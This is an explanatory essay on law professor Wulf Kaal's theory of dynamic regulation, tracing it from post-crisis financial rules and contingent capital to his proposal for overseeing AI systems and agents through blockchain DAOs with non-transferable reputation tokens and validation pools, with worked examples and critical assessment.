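# Wulf Kaal's case for dynamic and decentralized regulation of AI

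## Wulf Kaal and the problem of law that lags behind technology

Wulf A. Kaal is a professor of law at the University of St. Thomas in Minneapolis. He writes about the regulation of finance and new technology, and for more than a decade he has complained that rules stay fixed while the markets and technologies they govern change. He proposes replacing fixed rules with dynamic regulation, his term for regulation that continually takes in new information and adjusts to it instead of reacting after a crisis. In later work he has also argued for governance by communities that organize themselves on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can easily alter. Most recently he has applied that idea to artificial intelligence.

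### From hedge funds to dynamic regulation

Kaal came to the subject through finance. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists two law degrees from the University of Illinois (2003 and 2005) and a doctorate in law and economics from Humboldt University in Berlin (2005). He was a banking associate at the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore in 2005 and 2006, and worked in the securities division of Goldman Sachs in London in 2007 and 2008. In 2009 he became an assistant professor at Mississippi College School of Law. He moved to St. Thomas in 2011 and has had tenure there since March 2013.

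The University of St. Thomas listed Kaal's title as Professor of Law in November 2026. *Professor Wulf Kaal*, a profile at the European Corporate Governance Institute, still lists him as a tenured associate professor. *Faculty Scholarship and Research* (2021), from the university's School of Law, also names him director of a Private Investment Fund Institute, which the university's current page does not mention.

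Kaal's early research dealt with hedge funds, which are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy individuals. He published a book in 2006 on regulating them through banking supervision, and an article in 2011 on regulating them through Basel III, the international capital standards for banks. He then studied contingent capital, which is bank debt that converts into shares, or loses value on the books, when a preset trigger shows that the bank is in trouble. Contingent capital would appeal to a critic of fixed rules because it responds to changes in a bank's condition without an amendment to the regulations.

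The phrase "dynamic regulation" appears in a research statement that the University of St. Thomas published around 2012. In it, Kaal complained of "stable rules", meaning those "that do not adjust to ever changing market and economic environments." He announced several articles and a book on the alternative, which he expected to emerge from combining approaches and experimenting with different legal regimes. So the theory predates his interest in blockchain, and he developed it for regulating banks and funds.

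### The pacing problem

Kaal's stable rules come from static rulemaking, in which legislatures or agencies make rules that stay fixed until someone formally amends them. When technology changes faster than the law that governs it, a gap opens that legal scholars call the pacing problem.

Hedge fund regulation, Kaal's own field, is an example of this lag if a new kind of fund counts as a new technology. For decades, American hedge funds could avoid most securities regulation if they met certain conditions, such as limits on who could invest. As the funds grew, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, tried repeatedly over about two decades to make them register. It adopted a registration rule in 2004, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the act required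 many managers of hedge funds and private equity funds to register and to disclose more about their business. Kaal then spent several years surveying the industry to find out what the new duties cost it and whether they changed anything.

The episode illustrates the lag, but it also shows that lag can have more than one cause. The SEC knew about hedge funds well before 2010 but lacked the legal authority to register their advisers, and better or faster information alone would not have given it that authority.

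Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the problem of law lagging behind technology in 2011, six years before Kaal and two co-authors published their best-known article on it, "Regulation Tomorrow". Marchant faulted all three branches of government because legislatures deadlock, agencies' regulations become rigid with age, and courts take years. As a result, he argued, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight. He illustrated the slowness of courts with an example he hoped was trivial. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up because they feared it could destroy the earth. The court declined to order a delay, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

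Marchant drew on older work. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, had written in 2007 about the law's race to keep up with technological change. American administrative lawyers had worried since at least the early 1990s about "ossification", the tendency of agency rulemaking to become so slow and laborious that agencies avoid it. That diagnosis met some resistance. In the title of a 2008 article on rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency from 2001 to 2005, Stephen Johnson asked whether ossification had ended. How slow agencies are is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by agency and type of rule.

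More recent authors have made the same complaint about AI. In *A collaborative effort to design and promote blockchain-based IP tools and standards* (2025), Stanford's CodeX Blockchain Group described the law as struggling to keep pace with generative AI and called for "private ordering", meaning rules that the parties in an industry make for themselves, as a quicker way to adapt. Kaal likewise responds to slow public law by proposing private mechanisms on a blockchain. But someone can accept that legislatures are slow without accepting that private arrangements would do the job better.

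Even quick legislatures would face a related difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that society has the most power over a technology early on, when its effects are unknown, and that the technology is hard to change by the time they are plain. A government in 1900, for example, could easily have steered the development of the motor car, but had no way to foresee suburbs, smog or road deaths. By 1970 all of these were visible, but millions of people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

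The dilemma and the pacing problem call for different remedies. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem, but if it acts early, it acts without enough knowledge, and its rule may be wrong on the day it takes effect. That is a reason to want rules that keep changing after they are adopted, as rules under Kaal's dynamic regulation are meant to do.

### The turn to blockchain and AI

Kaal began writing about blockchain in 2017, with articles on what the technology could do for private investment funds, his old subject. Within a year he was also designing systems. In January and February 2018 he posted two technical papers with his frequent co-author Craig Calcaterra, one on a method for securing a blockchain and one on measuring a person's reputation within a field of expertise. They later published a book, *Decentralization*, which Kaal dates to 2020 on his CV and to 2021 in a later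 citation.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that automatically carries out agreed terms. It might release a payment once a buyer has confirmed delivery. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that manages its money and makes decisions through smart contracts and members' votes. When members of a DAO vote to pay a bill, the program counts the votes and sends the money itself, whereas an ordinary club would need its treasurer to make the payment.

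According to *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), people in blockchain circles began imagining decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) around 2013 as digital substitutes for traditional organizations. *DAO Spec*, which is based on a 2018 paper by Calcaterra and gives instructions for building a DAO, describes the organization as a group of experts who want to present a united front. It calls the group autonomous because code executes its rules without human intervention, and decentralized because several parties run that code and verify one another's results.

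Web3 is a collective name for internet services built on blockchains, including smart contracts and DAOs. Others besides Kaal want to use it for oversight. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (2024) proposes a global registry of AI agents built on Web3 technology, arguing that existing frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act fall short.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Genasci Smith, Wu and King, in *Designing Loyalty*, contrast it with a chatbot, which returns text, such as a holiday itinerary, and waits for the next prompt. An agent can use outside tools and databases, work with other agents, and choose its own next steps toward the goal.

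Kaal's first article with AI in its title, published in 2021, was about how decentralized systems could improve AI. He published four more between March and August 2024, including *AI Learning* (2024), on using decentralized governance to produce better data for AI systems to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence: The Final Frontier* (2025) followed. By late 2026 the University of St. Thomas was describing his central question as how AI agents can coordinate, validate one another's work and build a reputation for which they are accountable.

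According to the same university page, this research program began more than a decade before the current wave of AI agents. His publications support this for dynamic regulation, which he was writing about by 2013, but his work on reputation dates from 2018. He developed that work for human members of online communities before extending it to machines.

### Roles in digital assets

Kaal also works in the industry whose tools he recommends. According to his CV, he advises central banks, policymakers, startups and private investment funds on digital assets and blockchain, particularly on "crypto economics", the design of incentives in such systems. He names venture capital funds and startups in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Asia and Europe among his clients. He has served as an expert in disputes over digital assets, and lists among them an arbitration between the crypto investment firms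 Pantera and Polychain. The economics consultancy Brattle presents him as one of its outside experts on its *Wulf Kaal* page.

Kaal's role in DEVxDAO, a grant-giving community in Switzerland that has operated since early 2021, is the closest to his proposals. The blockchain company Casper Labs conceived and funded the community, and tasked it with vetting and overseeing a $250 million investment in blockchain adoption. *A New Collaboration in Advanced Communities* (2023), a DEVxDAO press release, credits DEVxDAO's design to Kaal "and other thought leaders". It also names him as the head of Menagerie, a venture that builds and runs online communities as a service. Menagerie was to help design a new community for XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large innovation prizes, and the project's grant covered reputation-based governance, voting and staking.

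Kaal also proposes reputation-based voting for AI. He has therefore seen such a system in operation, as few law professors have, and has had a professional stake in its success. Neither his 2024 CV nor the university's current page lists DEVxDAO or Menagerie, so anyone relying on them would miss the connection.

Since 2018, Kaal has sat on the editorial board of the Journal of the British Blockchain Association and reviewed submissions for the Stanford Journal of Blockchain Law & Policy. Both journals have published his articles. He advocates blockchain innovation in law and corporate governance, and the British Blockchain Association's announcement, *Professor Dr. Wulf Kaal joins the JBBA Editorial Board*, called him "perhaps the most widely published proponent" of it.

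### Main works

Kaal's *Blockchain Governance, DAOs, & the Future of Regulation*, an online collection of his papers, holds 121 items in twelve fields, in formats for both AI agents and human readers. The papers have received very different kinds of scrutiny. In a peer-reviewed journal, other specialists assess a manuscript before publication, and the journal behind Kaal's *Reputation as Capital* (2023) also published the record of its peer review. Most American law reviews leave selection and editing to law students. SSRN is an online repository where scholars post papers without peer review.

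Kaal published his theory of dynamic regulation mainly in law reviews, but much of his work on AI has appeared only on SSRN. It is less clear where two of the AI papers were published. Kaal's CV lists "AI Learning" under the International Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, but the university's record lists it as a preprint. The CV also lists "AI Governance Via Web3 Reputation System" (August 2024) under the Stanford blockchain journal, but links to the SSRN version.

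Peer-reviewed journals:

- 2019: "Why 'Blockchain' Will Disrupt Corporate Organizations", with Mark Fenwick and Erik Vermeulen, Journal of the British Blockchain Association
- 2023: *Reputation as Capital*, on DAOs as an alternative to venture capital, Journal of Risk and Financial Management

Student-edited law reviews:

- 2012: "Contingent Capital in Executive Compensation", Washington and Lee Law Review
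- 2013: "Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry", Wake Forest Law Review
- 2017: "Dynamic Regulation via Contingent Capital", Annual Review of Banking and Financial Law
- 2017: "Regulation Tomorrow: What Happens When Technology Is Faster Than the Law?", with Fenwick and Vermeulen, American University Business Law Review

Unreviewed papers on SSRN:

- February 2018: "Blockchain Infrastructure for Measuring Domain-Specific Reputation in Autonomous Decentralized and Anonymous Systems", with Calcaterra and a third author
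- April 2024: "AI Governance"
- June 2024: "How AI Models are Optimized Through Web3 Governance"
- September 2024: "The Future of Law - Dynamic Web3 Governance"
- 2025: *Artificial Intelligence: The Final Frontier*

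## Kaal's theory of dynamic regulation and its origins in finance

Kaal developed his theory for banks in the years after the financial crisis that began in 2007. In *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry*, Kaal (2013) argued that American lawmakers write financial rules after a crisis, tailor them to the problems of that moment, and make little provision for problems that nobody can yet describe. He wanted regulators to have a steady supply of information from inside the industry so that they could act before the next crisis. By 2016 he had extended the argument from banks to new technology in general.

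### Why financial rules trail behind crises

The United States has had more than a dozen banking crises since 1792, and new regulation has followed most of its financial crises. After more than seventy years of relative quiet, Congress overhauled corporate governance rules twice in eight years. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010.

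Kaal attributes the timing to how interest groups organize. Banks usually dominate financial rulemaking because they are few and well organized, while investors are many and scattered, and each has too little at stake to campaign for stricter rules. After a crash, politicians can win support by taking up the investors' cause, and Congress legislates in a hurry, with incomplete information about what went wrong. Once markets recover, the public loses interest and the industry gets some of the new rules relaxed. Kaal calls this rise and fall of oversight the "regulatory sine curve", a term he took from John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia.

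His best example is section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the law Congress passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The section required outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Companies complained about the cost, and in 2007 the board that oversees auditors replaced its standard with a lighter one. Congress then used the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, to exempt companies with a market value of $75 million or less. In 2012 the JOBS Act also exempted "emerging growth companies", those with annual revenues below $1 billion.

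Other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley remained law but had little effect. Section 307 required lawyers to report serious wrongdoing up the company's chain of command, but Kaal found no evidence that the SEC had ever charged a lawyer under it. Section 402 banned companies from lending to their own directors and officers, but the SEC never explained what the ban covered. Twenty-five law firms agreed on an interpretation among themselves, and the SEC went along with it.

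In Kaal's account, banking crises share four stages: a shock such as a new technology raises hopes, credit expands, optimism fades, and banks fail. Regulation now starts to tighten only as optimism fades, and it peaks after the failures. Kaal thinks this cycle may be inevitable but that better timing could make it less costly. He proposes tightening regulation during the credit expansion.

He draws this as two waves, a cosine for economic conditions and a sine for the intensity of regulation. The waves have the same shape and lie a quarter of a cycle apart. If the economy is at its best at the top of the cosine, regulation peaks when conditions have fallen halfway, a quarter of a cycle before they reach bottom. The sine measures how fast the cosine is falling, so regulators who followed it would respond to the speed of a decline without waiting to see how deep it went. Kaal also sketches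 a more modest version, in which regulation tracks the signs of trouble closely but does not get ahead of them. He fits neither drawing to data and says he does not claim that the lines describe a real relationship.

### Information, feedback and anticipation

Kaal would change the timing of regulation by first changing the information regulators use. He argues that they rely too much on information they gather centrally, and he wants them to use decentralized information, meaning knowledge found in individual banks and markets. This includes how a particular bank's managers make decisions, what incentives they have, and how they would probably react to a surprise.

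This information has to keep flowing after a rule takes effect. Kaal says "feedback effects" occur when public and private rulemakers exchange information, or when the results of a rule reach the people who can revise it. He also suggests that several jurisdictions try different mixtures of fixed rules, market solutions and private arrangements at the same time and compare the results.

Kaal uses "anticipation" to mean revising a rule before it has visibly failed, which regulators could do with better information and feedback. He argues that lawmakers currently learn by trial and error. They adopt a rule as if it were the best possible one, wait until its faults appear, and then adopt another on the same assumption.

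Most of the scholars who used the term "dynamic regulation" before Kaal wrote about telecommunications, where technology changed so fast that regulators seemed to need adjustable rules. Kaal saw a parallel in the pace of financial innovation. He proposed dynamic elements only as a supplement to the existing rules. Regulators could use them, among other things, to see when a new fixed rule was needed.

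### Contingent capital as a model

Kaal's main example is contingent capital, the bank debt with a preset trigger that he had studied earlier. The trigger can be a fall in the bank's share price, a rise in the cost of insuring against its default, or a drop in its capital ratio, the ratio of its equity to its assets. Equity is what a bank owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce equity first, so a bank with little of it can fail quickly.

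An imaginary bank has $100 billion of assets, funded by $8 billion of equity, $5 billion of convertible debt and $87 billion of deposits and other debt. The convertible debt turns into shares if equity falls below 7% of assets. The bank then loses $2 billion on bad loans.

| Billions of dollars | Before the loss | After the loss | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Deposits and other debt | 87 | 87 | 87 |
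| Convertible debt | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 8.0% | 6.1% | 11.2% |

The loss pushes the ratio below the trigger, and the $5 billion of debt becomes equity. A loss of about $1.1 billion would have been enough. No new money enters the bank, but it now owes $5 billion less and can absorb a further $11 billion of losses before its debts exceed its assets. Nobody has to amend a regulation, find new investors in the middle of a panic or ask taxpayers for a bailout.

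*Dynamic Regulation via Contingent Capital* (Kaal, 2017) gives three reasons for calling such debt a dynamic regulatory mechanism. One is that the extra capital arrives only when the bank needs it. Kaal suggests this may be more efficient than making every bank hold more equity all the time. He also describes designs that convert only as much debt as the bank needs. In the example, converting about $0.9 billion would have brought the ratio back to 7%.

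Another reason is that a conversion gives regulators information. Managers have a strong incentive to avoid one, so when it happens, regulators learn that the managers could not prevent it. Kaal argues that a centralized system would need months or years to produce the same information. Regulators could open an investigation at once and ask whether other banks had the same weakness and whether the whole industry needed a new rule.

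His remaining reason is that the prospect of conversion should make managers and shareholders more cautious before anything goes wrong. Conversion creates new shares, so the existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the bank. If the former creditors in the example received shares in proportion to the $5 billion they gave up, the old shareholders would keep about 55%. Shareholders should therefore be less eager to push managers into risky lending, and managers who hold stock options would have their own money to lose as well.

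Kaal says these effects fit his theory because conversion gives regulators better information and feedback and lets them act early. The contract between the bank and its creditors adjusts automatically, but the regulations change only if officials notice the signal and act on it.

By the time Kaal wrote, some large European banks had issued contingent capital. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act authorized the Federal Reserve to use it and ordered a study of its feasibility. Kaal concedes that most of its design features, including the triggers, are underdeveloped. A trigger that depends on a bank's accounts may react late, because banks update their accounts infrequently. Traders might manipulate a trigger that depends on market prices.

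Kaal saw similar potential in agreements between the government and companies accused of wrongdoing. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors hold off on charges while the company carries out reforms and discloses information. Prosecutors rarely used these agreements before 2003 but concluded almost 300 in the following decade. A corporate integrity agreement, which the government mostly uses with healthcare companies, can let inspectors examine a company's compliance records and visit its premises. Kaal proposed using both kinds widely in finance. Each agreement would show regulators how one institution had gone wrong, and they could then judge whether others in the same market needed a new rule.

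### From finance to disruptive technology

In 2016 Kaal began to present financial crises as one case of a wider problem. In *Dynamic Regulation to Curtail Excessive Corporate Risk-Taking*, a reply to the law professor Steven Schwarcz, Kaal (2016) argued that trust in stable, optimal rules helps perpetuate excessive risk-taking and the cycle of crises. He added that this trust may be unjustified when disruptive innovation is growing exponentially.

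He took up that innovation in *Regulation Tomorrow* (2016), an article with Mark Fenwick and Erik Vermeulen. They issued it as a discussion paper that September, published it in a law review in 2017, and later reworked it as a book chapter. They start from the pacing problem but concentrate on how it looks to an official deciding what to regulate, when and how.

Such an official usually has few established facts about a new technology. The product may still be changing, its harms may not have appeared, and experts may disagree. According to the three authors, regulators in this position believe they must either regulate without sufficient facts, which the authors call reckless, or do nothing, which the authors call paralysis.

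Officials tend to choose caution, which leaves in force rules that legislators wrote for older products. Companies that sell those products already comply with the rules, but a newcomer's product may fit no existing category or need an approval that nobody is ready to give. The officials' caution therefore protects the status quo, and new technology reaches the market late or with difficulty.

The theory of dynamic regulation draws on critics of the precautionary principle, which holds that whoever introduces a new technology should first prove it safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that both action and inaction carry risks. Jonathan Adler, another law professor, gives the example of pesticides. A new pesticide may be less harmful than one that farmers have used for decades, and a regulator who holds it back keeps the older one in use.

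Established businesses can also have strong reasons to defend the old rules. After ride-hailing services such as Uber arrived in San Francisco, average monthly trips per taxi fell from 1,424 in March 2012 to 504 in July 2014. The authors cite these figures along with older research on how agencies come to sympathize with the industries they regulate. An agency that hears mainly from taxi companies may come to share their view of a new service.

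### Three strategies for regulators

*Regulation Tomorrow* calls for lawmaking that is "more proactive, dynamic, and responsive" and proposes three strategies. One, which Kaal and Vermeulen developed in a separate article, is to watch investment data for early signs of which technologies will matter.

Another is to regulate through principles and to treat policy as an experiment. A principle sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it, whereas a detailed rule prescribes the method. A detailed rule for delivery drones might require a particular type of collision sensor, which could become obsolete within a few years. A principle that required operators to keep their drones from hitting people would still make sense after the sensors had changed. Regulators could then compare how different companies or countries had met the same goal.

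The remaining strategy is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. The idea comes from a 2015 proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. A firm without a full licence would receive a restricted one and could test its product on the market without first meeting all the usual requirements. The regulator had to work out which requirements it could lower, how to protect customers during the trial, and what European Union law allowed.

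Suppose a startup has built a new payment app. In a sandbox, it might serve 500 customers for six months, with a cap on the size of each payment. The regulator would see which complaints came in and whether any money went missing, and could use that experience when writing rules for all such apps. Kaal had wanted this feedback from banks, and the sandbox lets the regulator get it before the product is in general use. Officials also don't have to choose between recklessness and paralysis, because they can gather facts without fully opening the market or keeping it closed.

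The paper treats artificial intelligence as one disruptive technology among several, listing it as a keyword alongside Airbnb, big data, drones and fintech (new technology in financial services). One example in the chapter version is the self-driving car. The authors cite an estimate that Google's car generated nearly a gigabyte of data every second, or about two million gigabytes in a year of typical American driving. They also cite a pair of commentators who advise regulators to be patient and let lawsuits deal with any harm, and another commentator who warns that hackers could interfere with the cars. This discussion predates ChatGPT and other chatbots built on large language models, and its questions are about how to bring a product to market safely.

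Fenwick and Vermeulen later returned to AI without Kaal. In *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they and Corrales Compagnucci apply dynamic regulation to a technology whose broad reach and uncertain effects make it hard for businesses and regulators to handle. They have in mind regulators who want to use AI innovation for regional economic growth. The earlier paper shared this interest in helping new technology succeed.

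### Reading investment data

In *How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation: From Facts to Data*, Kaal and Vermeulen (2017) worked out the investment strategy. They argue that regulators usually respond to facts, such as a bank failure or an injury that has already happened. They want regulators to respond to data, which can show a trend while it is still forming.

They looked for such trends in venture capital, the money that specialized investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. Their dataset covers more than 77,000 deals from 2005 to 2015, in which over 35,000 American companies raised money. Young companies often raise money in several rounds, so a record of deals can show whether investors are gaining or losing interest in a technology.

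Kaal (2016), in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data*, proposes using investment as a proxy for the need to regulate. Startups are usually the companies that challenge existing laws, and commercial databases such as CB Insights, PitchBook and Mattermark record who invests in them. Kaal believes these records allow accurate predictions of the next "big thing".

A regulator could start by listing the technologies that attract the most money. If deals in delivery drones rose from five a year to sixty, for example, an aviation authority would have reason to study the drones before they became common. If investors abandoned another technology, the authority could stop spending time on it. Investment data can give regulators early notice because investors usually pay for a product's development before the public can buy it.

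Investment data may also help a regulator decide what a technology includes. "Drones" could mean toys, cameras or delivery vehicles, and a regulator could look at the kind of company that investors are backing to see which of these needs attention. Kaal writes that data can suggest what to regulate and when, but how to regulate only "to a certain extent". The deals show only where investors expect to make money, and Kaal and Vermeulen infer a need for regulation from that.

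The method has the same logic as contingent capital. In both cases, the regulator uses information that people with their own money at stake produce in the course of their business. A debt conversion shows that a bank is in trouble, while a surge of venture capital into a technology suggests that the technology may soon be widespread.

### Faster rules and private rules

Public authorities would stay in charge under all of these proposals. The Federal Reserve would decide how to respond to a debt conversion, prosecutors would negotiate the terms of a company's reforms, and the financial regulator would choose which firms entered a sandbox. Private parties would supply information and sometimes set contract terms, but the state would still make the law, and its officials would learn sooner when to change it.

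Making regulation dynamic is a different reform from moving rulemaking away from the state. In a footnote to the 2013 article, Kaal distinguished dynamic regulation from private ordering, in which public authorities share regulatory power with private parties, and from self-regulation, in which companies voluntarily follow stricter standards. He was less strict about the distinction in the main text, where he recommended a mixture of mandatory rules, market solutions and private ordering. He also saw an advantage of contingent capital in the fact that banks and investors negotiate the triggers themselves, beyond the regulator's discretion.

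The Sarbanes-Oxley ban on company loans led to an example of a shift to private rulemaking. When the twenty-five law firms agreed on what the ban meant, they did work that Congress had left to the SEC. Kaal described this as another case of politically motivated rulemaking that later had to be scaled back, not as a model.

Kaal's argument from the pacing problem is an argument for changing rules faster, and he would need further reasons to show that private communities should make them, because the speed of change does not depend on who makes the rules. A legislature could let an agency update a safety standard every month, and the standard would still be public law. An industry association could also leave its own code of conduct unchanged for thirty years.

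## Kaal's proposal to oversee AI through blockchain reputation systems

Kaal's financial proposals left the power to make rules with public officials. In his work on blockchain, he proposes giving much of that power to communities of experts, who judge one another's work and vote according to their reputation. Members hold this reputation as reputation tokens, or REP. They earn REP when other members approve their work, and they can also lose it.

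### The case against central control

Kaal faulted financial regulators for missing what people inside each bank know. A central regulator of AI would similarly lack the knowledge of developers, who know what data a model learned from, and users, who are often the first to see its mistakes. A doctor, for example, may notice an error that a general inspector would miss. In *Decentralized Governance to Optimize Human Output Datasets for AI Learning*, the journal version of "AI Learning", Kaal (2024) proposed using decentralized governance to improve training data.

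In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, an Oxford law blog summary of his 2020 article on how DAOs govern themselves and what legal form they should take, Kaal argued that a DAO is a global organization that fits badly into national law. To exist legally in a country, a DAO typically needs a representative there. Kaal thinks the representative centralizes the DAO, and that a centralized DAO has failed. But if a DAO has no legal recognition, a court might treat it as a partnership and hold each member liable for all of its debts. Kaal would prefer a jurisdiction that limits members' liability and doesn't require a representative. Until one exists, he wants DAOs to try different legal arrangements around the world, much as he wanted regulators to experiment.

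Craig Calcaterra, Kaal's frequent co-author, made the argument about borders specifically for AI in a 2023 discussion on DAO Governance Wiki's *Talk:AI Governance DAO*. He wrote that separate national or state bodies would not be effective because the internet has made information technology global. His collaborator Jonathan Kung disagreed, saying that the United Nations was ineffective and that he expected people to work out global problems at a smaller scale first.

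Kaal's ideal DAO would also be difficult to hold responsible. He describes an organization that no jurisdiction can capture, and he wants it to do without a representative. If it approved a harmful AI system, an injured person would lack the most obvious party to sue.

Kaal's proposal does not depend on the faults of a particular law. The criticism of the European Union's AI Act in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* comes from other authors.

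### From the book to a design

The DAO Governance Framework, a software project for building DAOs, is based partly on Kaal and Calcaterra's book *Decentralization*. According to DAO Governance Wiki's *DAO Governance Framework project*, the first version follows the book and two papers from 2018, one by Calcaterra alone and the other by Calcaterra, Kaal and Vlad Andrei. The later documents, including those on AI, are mostly by Calcaterra and Kung. The framework shows how Kaal's idea could work in detail, though he may not agree with every rule in it.

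The design's main parts are a "bench" of expert members, customers outside the DAO who pay them for work, and the Forum, a permanent record of what the experts have done. Members hold different kinds of REP for different kinds of expertise, so a good programmer does not automatically get a large vote on medical questions.

### Why members should earn their votes

In many DAOs, people vote with tokens that anyone can buy. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "whales", or very large holders, often determines the result. In a hypothetical example from *Open-Source DAO Framework*, a funding application by Calcaterra and Kung, a DAO for pharmaceutical research gives each coin one vote. A large drug company buys a quarter of the coins for about $50 million, signs up a few interns as members, and keeps buying for six to nine months. It can then delay the DAO's decisions and bribe other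 members to help.

Members cannot sell or transfer REP, which closes that route. Weighting votes by REP also offers some protection against a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities to gain influence. A member who earns 100 REP across ten accounts has the same voting power as one who earns 100 REP in a single account.

Money can still buy influence indirectly, because the DAO creates new REP in proportion to the fees that customers pay. Suppose a DAO has 1,100 REP and creates one more for every dollar. A company orders a $1,000 job, and a random draw assigns it to one of the company's own employees. If the members approve the work, the employee receives at least 500 REP under the rules below, or almost a quarter of the new total. This is harder than buying coins on an exchange, because the employee has to be drawn and pass a review, and the fee goes to the whole membership,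 but a rich company could keep placing orders.

New REP also dilutes old REP, and Calcaterra and Kung expect this to keep power from concentrating. A member with 400 of 1,000 REP has 40% of the votes, but that share falls to 20% if the member stops working while the DAO creates another 1,000. Dilution restrains a leading member less if they keep working, because members who stake more REP are more likely to be drawn for jobs, so those who already have a lot can also expect to earn a lot.

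### How a validation pool works

A validation pool is a vote in which members stake REP for or against a piece of work or a proposal. DAO Governance Wiki's *DAO Governance Framework* describes the process from the customer's order onward.

The customer chooses a job and deposits the fee in a smart contract. Members who want the job stake some of their REP, and the contract picks one of them at random. That member does the work and posts evidence of it to the Forum. The contract opens a pool and creates new REP in proportion to the fee. It stakes half of the new REP in favor of the work, in the worker's name, and half against it, in nobody's name, so the new tokens favor neither side. The other members then add their own stakes.

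When voting closes, the side with enough REP wins, and its members share the losing side's stakes. The DAO then divides the customer's fee among all its members according to their REP. The worker receives no separate payment. Members who do good work get a larger share of all future fees, which gives them a reason to care whether customers return.

The following example pool uses invented numbers. Ana has done a $100 job for a DAO with four members and 1,000 REP. The DAO creates one REP per dollar, a simple majority of staked REP wins, and losers forfeit everything they staked. The example leaves out the REP that Ana staked to get the job.

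| Member | REP before | Stake | REP after | Share of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 50 new REP for | 175 | $15.91 |
| Ben | 300 | 90 for | 345 | $31.36 |
| Chloe | 400 | 60 for | 430 | $39.09 |
| Dev | 200 | 50 against | 150 | $13.64 |
| Nobody | 0 | 50 new REP against | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 for, 100 against | 1,100 | $100 |

The work passes by 200 REP to 100. Ana keeps the 50 new REP in her name, and the winners divide the 100 REP on the losing side. Ana put up a quarter of the winning stakes, so she gets 25 REP, while Ben gets 45 and Chloe gets 30. Even if Dev had not taken part, the winners would have shared the 50 unassigned REP, so members always have something to gain from reviewing good work.

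If Ben and Chloe had voted with Dev, Ana would have earned nothing and the three reviewers would have shared all 100 new REP. Ana would also have lost whatever she had staked to get the job, because that stake automatically counts in favor of the work under DAO Governance Wiki's *DGF Smart Contract Specs*.

Dev loses 50 REP in the example even if he was right that the work was bad. The pool rewards members for siding with the majority, which encourages accuracy only if most members usually judge well. A member who expects the others to miss an error can protect his REP by approving the work or by not voting.

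### Later citations and new rules

A member's reputation can still change after a vote. Each post in the Forum can cite earlier posts and give each citation a weight between -1 and 1. A positive citation passes some of the new REP to the author of the earlier post, and a negative citation takes REP away from that author.

If Ana's post had cited an old method of Ben's with a weight of 0.2, Ben would have received 10 of her 50 new REP. Suppose another member later finds a mistake in Ana's work and publishes a correction that earns 50 REP. If the correction cites Ana's post with a weight of -0.5, Ana loses 25 REP to the correction's author. The project's technical specification limits her loss to what the post had earned.

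Citations let a DAO reward work that turns out to be useful and to correct approvals that turn out to be wrong. But they also create an awkward incentive, since an author loses REP by crediting a colleague and gains it by attacking one. Other members are supposed to prevent abuse by voting against posts with unfair citations.

Members can change the DAO's own rules through a slower procedure. Under the specification, members who together hold 10% of all REP must first confirm that they know about a proposal. The proposal must then win three votes, each with at least two-thirds of the staked REP and 50% participation. Nobody can lose REP in the first vote. Members on the losing side forfeit 1% of their stakes in the second vote and all of them in the third, so members can test opinion before they risk their full stakes.

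This part of the design comes closest to dynamic regulation, because the DAO has a standing procedure for revising its rules and the software can apply changes immediately. The rules still do not adjust automatically, since someone has to notice a problem and write a proposal, and half the members have to take part.

### Judging training data

The system would suit training data well, because customers can order data preparation and experts can check it. A company that wants an AI system to read chest scans could pay a DAO of radiologists to label 1,000 of them. One radiologist would label the scans, others would check the work and stake REP, and the company would use the labels only if they passed. If a later study showed that some labels were wrong, its author could post a correction and take REP from the radiologist who made the mistake.

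The DAO would still need members to look at the scans themselves. In DAO Governance Wiki's *AI Governance DAO governance process*, routine checking is automatic, and each member's software runs a script that examines the evidence and votes. If all members use the same version of the script, these votes are unanimous. A script can confirm that a worker used the right contract and delivered 1,000 labels, but it could not confirm that a shadow on a scan is a tumor unless it could already do the work the company is training its AI to do.

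### Judging the outputs of AI systems

A DAO could judge the outputs of a finished model in the same way, but a popular chatbot produces more answers in a day than any group of experts could read. The specification allows a member to bundle many items into one pool, which lowers blockchain fees but doesn't reduce the reading. A DAO would probably have to check samples or let other AI systems do the first round of review.

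The reputation system would also need someone to pay for its reviews. A developer might pay if users demanded them, but a developer with a dangerous model has little reason to order an inspection that the model might fail. A public regulator can require an inspection even when the developer doesn't want one.

### Judging AI agents

Kaal currently researches AI agents. In a validation pool, an agent might have its own REP account. It would stake REP to get a job and post its results, and it would gain or lose REP when others voted. An agent that booked the wrong flights or leaked a customer's data would lose REP, which would reduce its votes, income and chances of getting more work.

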